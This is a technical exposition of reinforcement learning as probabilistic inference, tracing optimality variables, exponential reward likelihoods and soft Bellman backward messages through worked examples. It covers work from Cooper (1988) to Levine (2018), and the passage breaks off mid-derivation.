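# Optimality variables: reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference

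## Decision problems, graphical models and Bayesian conditioning

Reinforcement learning studies how to choose a sequence of actions to maximize total reward. Probabilistic inference calculates how likely unseen events are, given observed ones. Since the late 1980s, researchers have found ways to restate reinforcement learning problems as inference problems. The version in wide use today adds to every step a yes-or-no *optimality variable*, which is more likely to be "yes" when the reward is high. Researchers then calculate which actions are probable, given that all these variables are "yes".

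Treating control as inference goes by many names. In the tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) lists Kalman duality, maximum entropy reinforcement learning, KL-divergence control and stochastic optimal control, and argues that they share a framework and an objective although their derivations differ. He restates control as inference mostly because it lets researchers try the many approximate inference methods from statistics and computer science on control problems.

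### The decision problem

In a sequential decision problem, an *agent* interacts with an *environment*. At each step t, the environment is in a *state* sₜ and the agent takes an *action* aₜ. The environment then returns a *reward* r(sₜ, aₜ), which is a single number, and moves to a new state. The probabilities of these moves, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), are the *dynamics*. The agent's *policy*, π(aₜ | sₜ), gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. An *episode* is one run from beginning to end, and the *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in it.

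This notation assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Murphy (2024), in the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this assumption does not lose generality in principle, because the state can include the whole past. In a conversation with a chatbot, one of his examples of an episode, the state would be everything both sides have written so far. The notation also assumes that the agent sees the state. Murphy reserves the name *Markov decision process* for this case, and treats noisy or partial observation as the more general one. Control engineers describe the same set-up as a controller acting on a plant, with costs to minimize instead of rewards to maximize.

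A *trajectory*, τ, is the full record of states and actions in one episode: s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to step T. Its probability is a product with one factor for the starting state, one for each choice of action and one for each move of the environment:

p(τ) = p(s₁) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) × ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Suppose a machine is either working or broken. Running a working machine gives a reward of 3 and breaks it with probability 0.2. Running a broken one gives no reward and leaves it broken. Repairing the machine gives a reward of −2 and always leaves it working. An episode lasts two steps and starts with a working machine. The operator's policy is to run a working machine with probability 0.9 and a broken one with probability 0.5, and otherwise to repair it. The trajectory in which the operator runs the machine, it breaks, and the operator repairs it has probability 1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 =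 0.09 and total reward 3 − 2 = 1.

The standard objective is the expected total reward, that is, the total reward of each trajectory weighted by the trajectory's probability:

J(π) = E[ ∑ₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], with τ drawn from p(τ)

For the operator above, it is 4.37. Running the machine at both steps, whatever its condition, gives 5.4, the highest value any policy achieves over two steps. With a third step, a repair at step two becomes worthwhile, since it costs 2 and makes it possible to earn 3. So the best action can depend on how many steps remain as well as on the state.

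In the formula for p(τ), the agent controls only the π factors. The environment determines the starting state and the dynamics. If the dynamics are known and the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, dynamic programming finds the best policy, as Murphy explains. Usually the dynamics are unknown or the table would be far too large, so the agent has to learn from experience.

Levine's notation also covers an open-loop *plan*, a list of actions fixed before the episode starts. The plan "run, then repair" repairs the machine at step two even if it is still working, whereas a policy can check first. If every action has exactly one possible outcome, checking gives the agent no new information, and the best plan earns as much reward as the best policy.

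Many formulations also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Levine shows that one can move the discount into the dynamics. At each step, whatever the agent does, the episode moves with probability 1 − γ to a final state in which the agent earns no further reward. The derivations can then omit γ without loss of generality.

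### Bayes' rule

To condition on an observation is to revise one's probabilities in the light of it. For a hypothesis h and an observation x, Bayes' rule gives the revised value:

p(h | x) = p(x | h) p(h) / p(x)

Here p(h) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the observation; p(x | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true; and p(h | x) is the *posterior*. The denominator p(x), often called the *evidence*, is the overall probability of the observation, summed over all hypotheses.

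Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use Jason Eisner's ice cream example in their textbook chapter *Hidden Markov Models*. A climatologist in 2799 must infer Baltimore's weather in the summer of 2020 from Eisner's diary, which records how many ice creams he ate each day. Each day is either hot or cold, and the first is hot with prior probability 0.8. Eisner eats three ice creams with probability 0.4 on a hot day and 0.1 on a cold one. The diary's first entry is three. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for hot and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for cold. These sum to the evidence, 0.34, so the posterior probability that the first day was hot is 0.32 / 0.34, or about 0.94.

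The evidence is the same for both hypotheses, so the climatologist could have ranked them without it. Writers therefore often drop it and replace the equals sign with "∝" (proportional to). Calculating the probabilities does require the evidence, which is a sum over all the hypotheses, and computing that sum is the hard part when there are billions of them.

### Hidden Markov models

A *directed graphical model* is a diagram of random variables, with arrows into each variable from the variables its probability directly depends on. The joint probability of all the variables is the product of each one's probability given the variables that point to it. The trajectory distribution has this form, with arrows from each state to the action the agent takes there, and from each state and action to the next state.

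The *hidden Markov model* is among the simplest useful graphical models. It consists of a chain of hidden states, each depending only on the one before, and a row of observations, each depending only on the hidden state at the same step. In their lecture notes *Markov Models*, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) give the example of weather forecasting, where the weather is the hidden chain and the forecaster sees only readings of temperature, pressure and wind.

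Eisner's diary becomes such a model once one day's weather affects the next. In Jurafsky and Martin's version, the next day is hot with probability 0.6 after a hot day and 0.5 after a cold one. The probabilities of eating one, two or three ice creams are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 on a hot day, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on a cold day. Suppose the diary records three, one and three ice creams on successive days. The joint probability of a weather sequence and the diary is a product of six factors, three for the weather and three for the ice creams. For hot, cold, hot it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0128, where 0.8 is the probability that the first day is hot. The products for the eight possible weather sequences sum to 0.028562, the evidence, and dividing each product by that sum gives the sequence's posterior probability.

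| Weather on days 1, 2, 3 | Joint probability with the diary | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| hot, cold, hot | 0.012800 | 44.8% |
| hot, hot, hot | 0.009216 | 32.3% |
| hot, cold, cold | 0.003200 | 11.2% |
| hot, hot, cold | 0.001536 | 5.4% |
| cold, cold, hot | 0.001000 | 3.5% |
| cold, hot, hot | 0.000480 | 1.7% |
| cold, cold, cold | 0.000250 | 0.9% |
| cold, hot, cold | 0.000080 | 0.3% |

(Jurafsky and Martin print hot, hot, hot as the best sequence, but their own probabilities favour hot, cold, hot.)

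The climatologist can use this table to find the most probable weather sequence, or add up the rows in which a particular day is hot to find the probability that it was hot. For the three days, these probabilities are about 94%, 40% and 82%. Zhu and Boedecker warn that combining the most probable state for each day may not give the most probable sequence, because it ignores the transitions between days, although here the two agree. The same distinction applies in control, where the most probable trajectory resembles a plan and the probabilities of actions in each state make up a policy.

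Listing every sequence soon becomes impossible. With two kinds of weather, a hundred days allow about 10³⁰ sequences. The standard remedy is to work along the chain one step at a time and store partial sums, and the amount of work then grows only in proportion to the number of days. For the weather on day two, the calculation needs one number from each side:

- From the left comes the probability of the diary up to day two together with the weather that day: 0.0404 for hot and 0.069 for cold.
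- From the right comes the probability of the remaining entries, given the weather on day two. Only the third day's three ice creams remain, so this is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28 for hot and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 for cold.

Multiplying the two numbers for each kind of weather and normalizing gives 0.0113 / 0.0286, the same 40% for hot. Without the third entry, the probability would have been 0.0404 / 0.1094, or 37%. The observation on day three has therefore changed the probability of the weather on day two. The inference approach to control depends on this kind of conditioning, because an agent must judge a present action by its later consequences.

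All the probabilities in the example were given in advance. Jurafsky and Martin, following a 1989 tutorial by Lawrence Rabiner, treat estimating those probabilities from data as a separate task from computing the evidence or finding the hidden sequence. Writers on control usually use "inference" to mean calculations that take the model as given. Economists might expect the word to mean estimation, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) specifies that this inference is "computation, not statistical inference".

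### Entropy and KL divergence

The derivations need two ways of measuring probability distributions. The *entropy* of a distribution q measures how spread out it is:

H(q) = −∑ₓ q(x) log q(x)

The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far q is from another distribution p over the same outcomes:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∑ₓ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

The KL divergence KL(q ‖ p) is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are equal. It is infinite if q gives some probability to an outcome that p rules out.

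With natural logarithms, a fair coin has entropy log 2 ≈ 0.693, the highest possible for two outcomes, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has entropy 0.325. The KL divergence of the biased coin from the fair one is 0.9 log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.368, while the divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is 0.511. The order of the arguments matters, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

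The figure of 0.368 is also the difference between the two entropies, 0.693 − 0.325. In general, the divergence of a distribution from the uniform one over n outcomes is log n minus its entropy, so keeping a policy's entropy high is the same as keeping the policy close to choosing uniformly at random. A policy has a separate distribution over actions for each state, so its entropy has to be an average over states. In *Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) average over the states that the policy itself visits.

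### Computing a posterior and fitting one

The diary calculation gave the exact posterior, but the same arithmetic is infeasible in larger problems with continuous states or unknown dynamics. The usual alternative is *variational inference*, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the member q with the smallest KL(q ‖ posterior). In practice, the search maximizes the variational lower bound, which we can estimate without knowing the evidence.

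If the family contains the true posterior, the search can reach it and the divergence falls to zero. If it does not, the result depends on what the family leaves out. Suppose the posterior over the weather on two days puts probability ½ on both being hot and ½ on both being cold, but the family contains only distributions in which the days are independent. A fair coin toss for each day gives probability ¼ to a hot day followed by a cold one, which the posterior rules out, so its divergence is infinite. The lowest divergence in the family is log 2, reached by putting all the probability on both days being hot, or all of it on both being cold. Either choice gives far more confidence than the evidence warrants, because the family excludes any dependence between the days.

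Such restrictions are sometimes deliberate. Levine describes the case in which q, like the trajectory distribution, is a chain of conditional distributions, and whoever fits q decides which of them may change and which stay fixed. In a decision problem, where the agent controls its own choices but not the environment, that decision affects the resulting behaviour.

### From observations to actions

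The diary problem and the decision problem have nearly the same structure. In each, a chain of states unfolds over time and is described by a product of local probabilities. The climatologist can also condition on the diary, but the graph of states, actions and next states contains no reward and so cannot favour one action over another. Treating control as inference therefore requires adding variables that serve the same purpose as the diary.

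According to Levine, either the model's most probable trajectory should be the one that an optimal policy would produce, or its posterior over actions in each state should be the optimal policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that a single model would be useful because the same graph could be queried both to find good behaviour from known rewards and to recover unknown rewards from observed behaviour. This all depends on whether a graphical model can be written down whose posterior over actions is a good policy.

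## Binary reward events and the exponential likelihood, 1988 to 2018

Conditioning requires an event, but a reward is a number. The earliest solution was to rescale the reward to lie between 0 and 1 and treat it as the probability that a binary variable equals 1. Researchers then differed over how many such variables an episode should have and whether to condition on them or maximize their probability.

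### Cooper's value node

Cooper (1988), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, worked with the diagrams that decision analysts draw. An influence diagram is a directed graphical model with extra nodes for the decisions and for the value of the outcome. Shachter had already solved such diagrams with one type of inference algorithm, and Cooper wanted a conversion that would work with any of them. He turned each decision into an ordinary random variable and the value v into a binary variable V:

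p(V = true) = (v + k₂) / k₁

Here k₁ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible values, and k₂ is the negative of the lowest. V is therefore true with probability 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best.

In his example, a hidden condition is present with probability 0.4, and a positive finding raises that to 0.62. Action 1 is worth 4 if the condition is present and −1 if it is absent. Action 2 is worth −3 if it is present and 7 if it is absent. The values run from −3 to 7, so adding k₂ = 3 and dividing by k₁ = 10 turns them into the probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 1. Given the positive finding, V is true with probability 0.51 under Action 1 and 0.38 under Action 2. Reversing the scaling for Action 1 gives its expected value, 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1. Because the scaling is linear, the action that makes V most probable always has the highest expected value.

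Cooper computes the probability of V given the evidence and each candidate action, and chooses the action that maximizes it. He never conditions on V being true, so the prior probabilities he has to give the actions have no effect. If he had conditioned on it, with equal priors, Bayes' rule would have given Action 1 a posterior probability of 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.38), or 57%, and Action 2 the other 43%. The ranking would be right, but an agent that sampled its actions from this posterior would choose the worse one 43% of the time.

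When there are several decisions, Cooper still uses a single V for the whole sequence and works backwards from the last decision, choosing the best option at each. He notes that the general form of this recursion is not new and cites Bellman's dynamic programming. The conversion adds a choice of algorithms. For instance, a doctor comparing treatments could estimate the value of each by random sampling when an exact calculation would take too long. Hard decision problems remain hard, since Cooper had shown that inference in these networks is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

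### Learning from rewarded actions

The probabilities in Cooper's problem are all known. *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) applied a similar idea to learning. *Expectation-maximization* (EM) is a general method for fitting a model with hidden variables. Its E-step computes the posterior over the hidden variables under the current parameters, and its M-step adjusts the parameters to fit that posterior. Repeating the two steps never lowers the probability of the observed data.

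EM can be applied to a one-step problem by treating the action as the hidden variable and a reward between 0 and 1 as the probability of an event R. The probability of R under a policy π is then ∑ₐ π(a) r(a), which is the expected reward, so any change that makes R more probable raises the expected reward. Dayan and Hinton used a mapping of this kind to analyse the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule that Hinton had proposed in 1989. They showed that under some circumstances the rule is guaranteed to increase the mean return, even though it can make large changes to the parameters.

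Suppose two actions have rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, and the policy starts by choosing each half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5. Given the reward event R, the posterior probabilities of the actions are 0.8 and 0.2. The M-step makes these the new policy, which has an expected reward of 0.68. A second round gives probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06 and an expected reward of 0.76. Further rounds move the remaining probability to the better action. EM therefore maximizes the probability of R by conditioning on it at every round, whereas conditioning only once would leave the agent with the 80–20 mixture.

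Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, generalized the EM approach for use on robots. They recast the problem of controlling a robot's movement in the space of its task as learning from immediate rewards. They argued that most known algorithms were too slow, did not scale to complex robots, or required the robot to try out randomly generated policies. In *reward-weighted regression*, the M-step becomes a curve-fitting problem in which the learner fits the policy to actions already taken, weighting each action by its reward. If a robot has pushed an object with forces of 1, 2 and 3 and received rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the weighting raises its average push from 2 to 2.5. Because negative rewards cannot serve as weights, a common substitute is an exponential of the reward.

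### Conditioning on a goal

Neither Cooper's value node nor the one-step reward event describes a chain of states in which an agent acts repeatedly. In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) treated planning in such a chain as inference. He made the actions hidden variables with prior distributions and computed their posterior, given that the agent reaches a goal state within a specified number of steps.

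This model has a goal but no reward. With a uniform prior, the most probable action sequence is the fixed plan with the best chance of reaching the goal. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that Attias has to fix the total time arbitrarily and that his plan does not maximize expected future reward. They raised the same objections to work by Verma and Rao, who looked for the most probable explanation, the likeliest sequence of states and actions together. This can favour a worse action. Suppose one action reaches the goal with probability 0.6, spread equally over ten routes, and another reaches it with probability 0.3 by a single route. The most probable trajectory uses the second action, because each of the ten routes has probability 0.06.

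### One reward at a random final step

Toussaint and Storkey wanted an inference problem whose solution was exactly the policy with the highest expected discounted return, for any rewards and without a fixed time limit. They rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and treated them as probabilities, as Cooper had done with values. They then replaced the endless decision problem with a mixture of finite ones. Each finite problem ends at a step N, counted from 0, and its only reward event occurs there. N is random, with prior probability (1 − γ)γᴺ.

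All the finite problems share the same policy and dynamics, so the expected reward at step N is the same as it would be in the endless problem. The probability of the reward event R, given the starting state and the policy, is therefore

p(R = 1) = ∑ɴ (1 − γ) γᴺ E[reward at step N] = (1 − γ) × expected discounted return

With γ = 0.9, the episode ends at step 0 with probability 0.1 and at step 1 with probability 0.09. If a policy earns rewards of 0.9 at step 0, 0.1 at step 1 and nothing afterwards, the reward event has probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.099. This is 1 − γ = 0.1 times the discounted return, 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.99. Since the factor 1 − γ is the same for every policy, the policy that makes the event most probable also has the highest return.

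Toussaint and Storkey search for that policy with EM. Their E-step conditions on the starting state and the reward event, and gives a posterior over states, actions and the final step. One forward and one backward pass are enough for all of the infinitely many finite problems, because the only observations are at the two ends. The standard M-step multiplies each action's current probability by its expected long-run value and renormalizes. They prefer a greedier version that gives all the probability to the best action in each state. With exact inference, EM with this greedier M-step is effectively policy iteration, a standard dynamic programming method, but with approximate inference it is a different algorithm.

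Toussaint and Storkey tested the planner in a maze of 100 × 100 cells in which each action led to a random move with probability 0.2. It needed fewer evaluations of the dynamics than value iteration or policy iteration because it used the starting state to skip states the agent was unlikely to reach. All three methods found the same policy for the states the agent was likely to visit. They warn against overstating the planner's advantage, since the older methods could gain similar efficiency.

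### Why a linear reward cannot go on every step

A reward event at a single random step gives the right objective, but the diary problem has an observation for every day. Attaching a reward event to every step would match that structure, and the standard methods for hidden Markov models would then apply directly. However, the probability that all the events occur is a product of the per-step probabilities, while a return is a sum of rewards.

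Compare an episode with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 with one whose rewards are 0.5 and 0.5. Their totals are equal. If each reward is the probability of an event at its own step, the probability that both events occur is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in the first episode and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second. Conditioning on both events therefore favours even rewards over uneven ones, and a single reward of zero rules out a whole episode, however good the rest of it is. The distortion can also reverse a ranking, as the last row of this table illustrates:

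| Rewards | Total | One event at a randomly chosen step | Events at both steps, probability r | Events at both steps, probability exp(r − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1.0, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

When per-step probabilities are linear in reward, the episode with the highest total reward is less probable than the one with evenly spread rewards. Exponential probabilities rank the three episodes by total reward, because exp(x) × exp(y) = exp(x + y).

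Suppose a step with reward r has an event of probability f(r), and f increases with r. For the product f(r₁) f(r₂) to depend only on the total r₁ + r₂, f must have the form f(r) = C exp(r / α), for some positive constants C and α. Changing C has the same effect as adding a fixed amount to every reward, and α sets how sharply the probability falls as the reward decreases. The exponential therefore follows from requiring one event per step and a posterior that depends on total reward, though Levine concedes that it may look arbitrary at first.

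The exponential solves the problem for a single trajectory. In a random environment, one action can lead to several trajectories, and the average of their exponentiated rewards is not the exponential of their average reward. Later work had to address the difficulties this causes.

### Exponentials in control theory

Control engineers had a natural route to the exponential because they minimize a sum of costs. In *A Bayesian View on Motor Control and Planning*, Toussaint and Goerick describe how researchers typically treat a cost as a negative log probability. A sum of local costs then corresponds to a probability distribution that is a product of local factors, and researchers can translate methods for minimizing the cost into methods for inference, and vice versa.

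Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, built an entire control problem out of this correspondence, without any binary variable. They took over a class of problems that Todorov had introduced in 2007. The system has free dynamics q, which describe how it moves if no one controls it. The controller chooses a different distribution p over trajectories, subject to two costs: the KL divergence of p from q, and a cost R for each state visited. The total is

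KL(p ‖ q) + E[ ∑ₜ R(sₜ) ]

Moving the state costs inside the logarithm turns this total into the divergence of p from the product q(τ) exp(−∑ₜ R(sₜ)). The sum of this product over all trajectories, Z, is not one. The total cost is lowest when p equals the product divided by Z, and the lowest cost is −log Z.

Suppose a system drifts to either of two states with probability ½, and the states have costs 0 and log 4, about 1.39. Multiplying each probability by exp(−cost) gives ½ × 1 and ½ × ¼, so Z = 0.625 and the best p gives the two states probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The total cost is −log 0.625 = 0.47, compared with 0.69 for either leaving the system alone or forcing it into the first state every time. The best controller is random because the KL term penalizes every departure from the uncontrolled dynamics.

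According to Kappen and colleagues, Todorov had shown in 2008 that the Bellman equation for these problems computes backward messages, as in an inference problem. Kappen and colleagues then identified the control cost itself with a KL divergence, which made finding the optimal control the same task as computing a posterior. Their approach is limited to problems where the control cost is a KL divergence.

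They tested the approach on stacking blocks. With four blocks on a ring of four positions and eight steps, exact inference found a plan for moving a tower from one position to another, with equal probability of moving the first block left or right. With four blocks on six positions and eleven steps, exact inference would have needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Belief propagation, a standard approximate method, found correct plans on four positions but failed to converge on larger rings. The cluster variation method, a more elaborate approximation, found a correct plan in every case they ran but took more computing time.

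In *Robot Trajectory Optimization Using Approximate Inference* (2009), Toussaint also started from trajectories, designing a probabilistic model in which the maximum-likelihood trajectory is the optimal one. If the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic, the model reproduces the classical solution of control theory. The exponential of a negative quadratic cost is Gaussian, so conditioning on low cost is a standard Gaussian calculation in this case. Toussaint used approximate inference for other problems and demonstrated the algorithm on a simulated humanoid robot with 39 degrees of freedom.

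Rawlik and colleagues combined the binary variable and the exponential in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* (2012). At each step they add a binary "task variable" that equals 1 with probability exp(−ηC), where C is the cost of the state and control at that step and η is a positive constant. They then condition on artificial observations that the variable is 1 at every step. Multiplying these probabilities by the trajectory distribution of a given policy yields an unnormalized posterior over trajectories. Apart from the sign convention, the same construction later spread through reinforcement learning, with the task variable renamed the optimality variable.

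Ziebart's 2010 work on maximum entropy also led to exponential weights, but he started from the problem of predicting the behaviour of people and other agents. He looked for the least committed distribution that matched his observations. Levine's 2018 tutorial combined these lines of work and supplied the notation that most later papers use.

### The optimality variable

Levine attaches to each step a binary *optimality variable* Oₜ, whose parents in the graph are the state and action at that step. With the temperature written out, its distribution is

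p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp( r(sₜ, aₜ) / α )

Levine sets α = 1. The optimality variables are the observations, like the ice creams in Eisner's example. The agent is told that they all equal 1, written O₁:T = 1, and infers the actions.

To find the posterior over trajectories, first write the joint probability of a trajectory and the observation. The graph gives one factor for each variable:

- p(s₁), for the starting state;
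- p(aₜ | sₜ) at each step, the *action prior*, which is the probability of the action before any conditioning;
- p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) at each step, for the dynamics;
- exp(r(sₜ, aₜ) / α) at each step, for the optimality variable.

Multiplied together, the factors for the starting state, actions and dynamics give p₀(τ), the probability that an agent acting according to the prior would produce the trajectory. The optimality factors combine into a single exponential of the total reward, R(τ) = ∑ₜ r(sₜ, aₜ). The joint probability is therefore p₀(τ) exp(R(τ) / α). Dividing by the evidence, which is the sum of this quantity over all trajectories, gives the *trajectory posterior*:

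p(τ | O₁:T = 1) = p₀(τ) exp( R(τ) / α ) / p(O₁:T = 1)

Levine leaves the action prior out of his graph because he assumes it is uniform, which makes it a constant factor that cancels. He notes that this loses no generality, since the reward can include a non-uniform prior. In the notation used here, that means adding α log p(aₜ | sₜ) to each step's reward.

If every action has exactly one possible outcome and the prior is uniform, p₀(τ) is the same for every trajectory that the environment allows, so the posterior depends only on total reward. The most probable trajectory is the one with the highest reward, and finding it is ordinary planning. The probability of other trajectories falls exponentially as their reward decreases. To obtain a policy instead of a plan, Levine uses the posterior probability of an action given the current state and the optimality of the present and later steps,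 p(aₜ | sₜ, Oₜ:T = 1). Earlier steps can be omitted because they carry no information about the action once the state is known.

The name of the variable is somewhat misleading. Levine describes Oₜ = 1 as meaning "time step t is optimal", but its probability depends on the reward of that one step, not on whether the agent has chosen well. In the three-step machine example, repairing a broken machine at the second step is the right decision, yet it has the lowest immediate reward of any action and so the lowest probability that Oₜ = 1. Inference accounts for the benefit of the repair only when it conditions on the later optimality variables as well as the current one.

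### Positive rewards

A probability cannot exceed 1, so exp(r / α) is a valid probability only if the reward is zero or negative. Running the working machine has a reward of 3, and exp(3) is about 20. Control engineers seldom notice this condition because their costs are usually non-negative, which keeps exp(−ηC) from exceeding 1, but positive rewards are common in reinforcement learning.

If the rewards have an upper limit r_max, the usual remedy is to subtract it from every reward:

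p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp( (r(sₜ, aₜ) − r_max) / α )

Subtracting r_max from the reward at each step multiplies the weight of every trajectory in a T-step episode by the same factor, exp(−T r_max / α). The evidence contains the same factor, so it cancels and the posterior does not change. Any constant above r_max would work equally well.

In the machine example, r_max = 3, and the shifted rewards are 0 for running a working machine, −3 for running a broken one and −5 for a repair. If the action prior gives running and repairing probability ½ each, a two-step episode has six possible trajectories:

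| Trajectory | Prior probability | Total reward | Posterior, α = 5 | Posterior, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run, still works, run | 20% | 6 | 44.9% | 97.1% |
| run, still works, repair | 20% | 1 | 16.5% | 0.7% |
| run, breaks, run | 5% | 3 | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| run, breaks, repair | 5% | 1 | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| repair, run | 25% | 1 | 20.7% | 0.8% |
| repair, repair | 25% | −4 | 7.6% | less than 0.1% |

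The first four rows sum to the posterior probability of running the machine at the first step, which is 72% at α = 5 and 99% at α = 1, compared with 50% in the prior.

The same numbers can be obtained by filtering simulated episodes in which the operator acts according to the prior. After each step, a coin is tossed that comes up heads with probability exp((r − r_max) / α), and the episode is discarded at the first tails. The surviving episodes follow the trajectory posterior, and the fraction that survive is the evidence, 45% here at α = 5 and 21% at α = 1. Subtracting 4 instead of 3 from each reward at α = 1 would leave the distribution of surviving episodes unchanged, but only about 3% would survive.

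The shift changes the relative probabilities of episodes that have different lengths. Suppose one episode ends after a single step with reward 3, and another lasts two steps with rewards 3 and 1. At α = 1 and with equal priors, the unshifted weights make the longer episode e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the shorter. After subtracting 3 from each reward, the totals are 0 and −2, and the shorter episode becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the longer. Subtracting a positive constant at each step penalizes length, and adding one rewards it. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same sensitivity, since an agent penalized at every step has a reason to finish early, but here the designer has to subtract the constant to get a valid probability.

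Padding the one-step episode with an empty second step of reward 0 removes the bias. The shift then applies to that step too, so the totals become −3 and −2 and the original preference returns. Alternatively, the designer can attach a single optimality variable to the whole episode and subtract the largest possible total once, so the episode's length does not affect the shift. This is the natural choice when the reward arrives only at the end, as when a language model receives one score for a complete response.

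### Factors in place of events

The shift is unnecessary if the model contains no reward event. In an *undirected* graphical model, the joint distribution is a product of non-negative functions, called factors or potentials, divided by the sum of that product over all configurations. A factor need not be a probability, so exp(r / α) is a valid factor whatever the sign of the reward. Multiplying these factors by the starting-state, action and dynamics probabilities and normalizing over trajectories gives the same trajectory posterior as before.

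Ziebart's model has this form. It is a *conditional random field*, an undirected model of some variables given others, here the trajectory given the starting state. Kappen and colleagues' solution has the same form, with their free dynamics in place of p₀ and their negative state cost in place of the reward.

Removing Oₜ barely changes the calculation, since the posterior uses the variable only at the value 1. With events, the normalizer is the evidence, the probability that every Oₜ is 1. With factors, it is a positive number that may exceed 1 and is not a probability. Factors still work when the reward has no upper limit, and so no r_max to subtract, provided that the sum over trajectories is finite.

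The exponential is only one possible likelihood for optimality. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) shows that some planning algorithms differ only in the likelihood they use. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples plans and refits its sampling distribution to the best of them, corresponds to a likelihood of 1 if a trajectory's total reward exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Conditioning on that event keeps every trajectory above the threshold at its prior weight, however far above it the reward is.

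### Temperature

Rewards and temperature enter the posterior only as the ratio r / α, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten. The constant η of Rawlik and colleagues is 1 / α, an inverse temperature. The term "temperature" comes from physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives a state of energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E / T), with T proportional to the temperature.

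At a high temperature the exponentials are all close to 1 and the posterior stays near the prior. At a low temperature the highest reward dominates, as the two posterior columns for the machine show. Levine describes ordinary reinforcement learning as the limit as the rewards grow without bound, and Millidge and colleagues describe it as the limit as the temperature goes to zero. In a deterministic environment, the limit of the trajectory posterior is the best plan. The machine is stochastic, and in its most probable trajectory at α = 1 it happens not to break down. The true chance of a breakdown after running it is 20%, but in the posterior it is 1.4%. Exact conditioning changes the machine's transition probabilities as well as the operator's actions, so recovering ordinary reinforcement learning in the limit for a stochastic environment requires an inference method that holds the dynamics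 fixed.

### Discounting

The discount can be moved into the dynamics by ending each episode with probability 1 − γ at every step. The episode length then has the same distribution as the final step in Toussaint and Storkey's mixture. But their model has a single reward event, at the last step, with a probability linear in the reward, while Levine's has an optimality variable at every step, including the empty steps after the episode has ended.

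Conditioning can therefore make the effective discount much heavier than the one the designer chose. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and α = 1, that ten steps remain, each with reward −1, and that the final state has reward 0. Before conditioning, the chance that the episode ends at the next move is 1%. Given that all the optimality variables equal 1, it is about 63%, because an early end avoids the remaining negative rewards and so makes that observation much more likely.

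Toussaint and Storkey's posterior over the final step shifts in a similar way, but this does no harm because they use the posterior only to find a better policy. They compare policies by the probability of the reward event, computed with the original distribution over lengths. In Levine's model, the discount keeps its intended value if the approximating distribution can change the agent's actions but not the probability of absorption.

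## Backward messages and soft Bellman equations

We found the posterior for the two-step machine by listing every trajectory, but the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon. Storing partial sums, as in the diary problem, is faster. With optimality variables, a single pass from the last step to the first gives the posterior policy, p(aₜ | sₜ, Oₜ:T = 1), in every state. The logarithms of the stored sums satisfy a version of the Bellman equation.

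### The two messages

A *backward message* is the probability that all optimality variables from step t onwards equal 1, given the situation at step t. Levine defines one message for a state and action together, and one for a state alone:

βₜ(sₜ, aₜ) = p(Oₜ:T = 1 | sₜ, aₜ)

βₜ(sₜ) = p(Oₜ:T = 1 | sₜ)

The messages are probabilities of the optimality variables, not of states or actions, so the messages for the different actions in a state need not sum to 1. The state message is the average of the state-action messages, weighted by the action prior:

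βₜ(s) = ∑ₐ p(a | s) βₜ(s, a)

At the last step only one optimality variable remains, so the base case is

β_T(s, a) = exp( r(s, a) / α )

At an earlier step, the variable Oₜ equals 1 with probability exp(r(s, a) / α). The environment then moves to some state s′, from which all the later variables equal 1 with probability βₜ₊₁(s′). Once s and a are known, Oₜ and the next state are independent, so these probabilities multiply. Summing over the possible next states gives the recursion:

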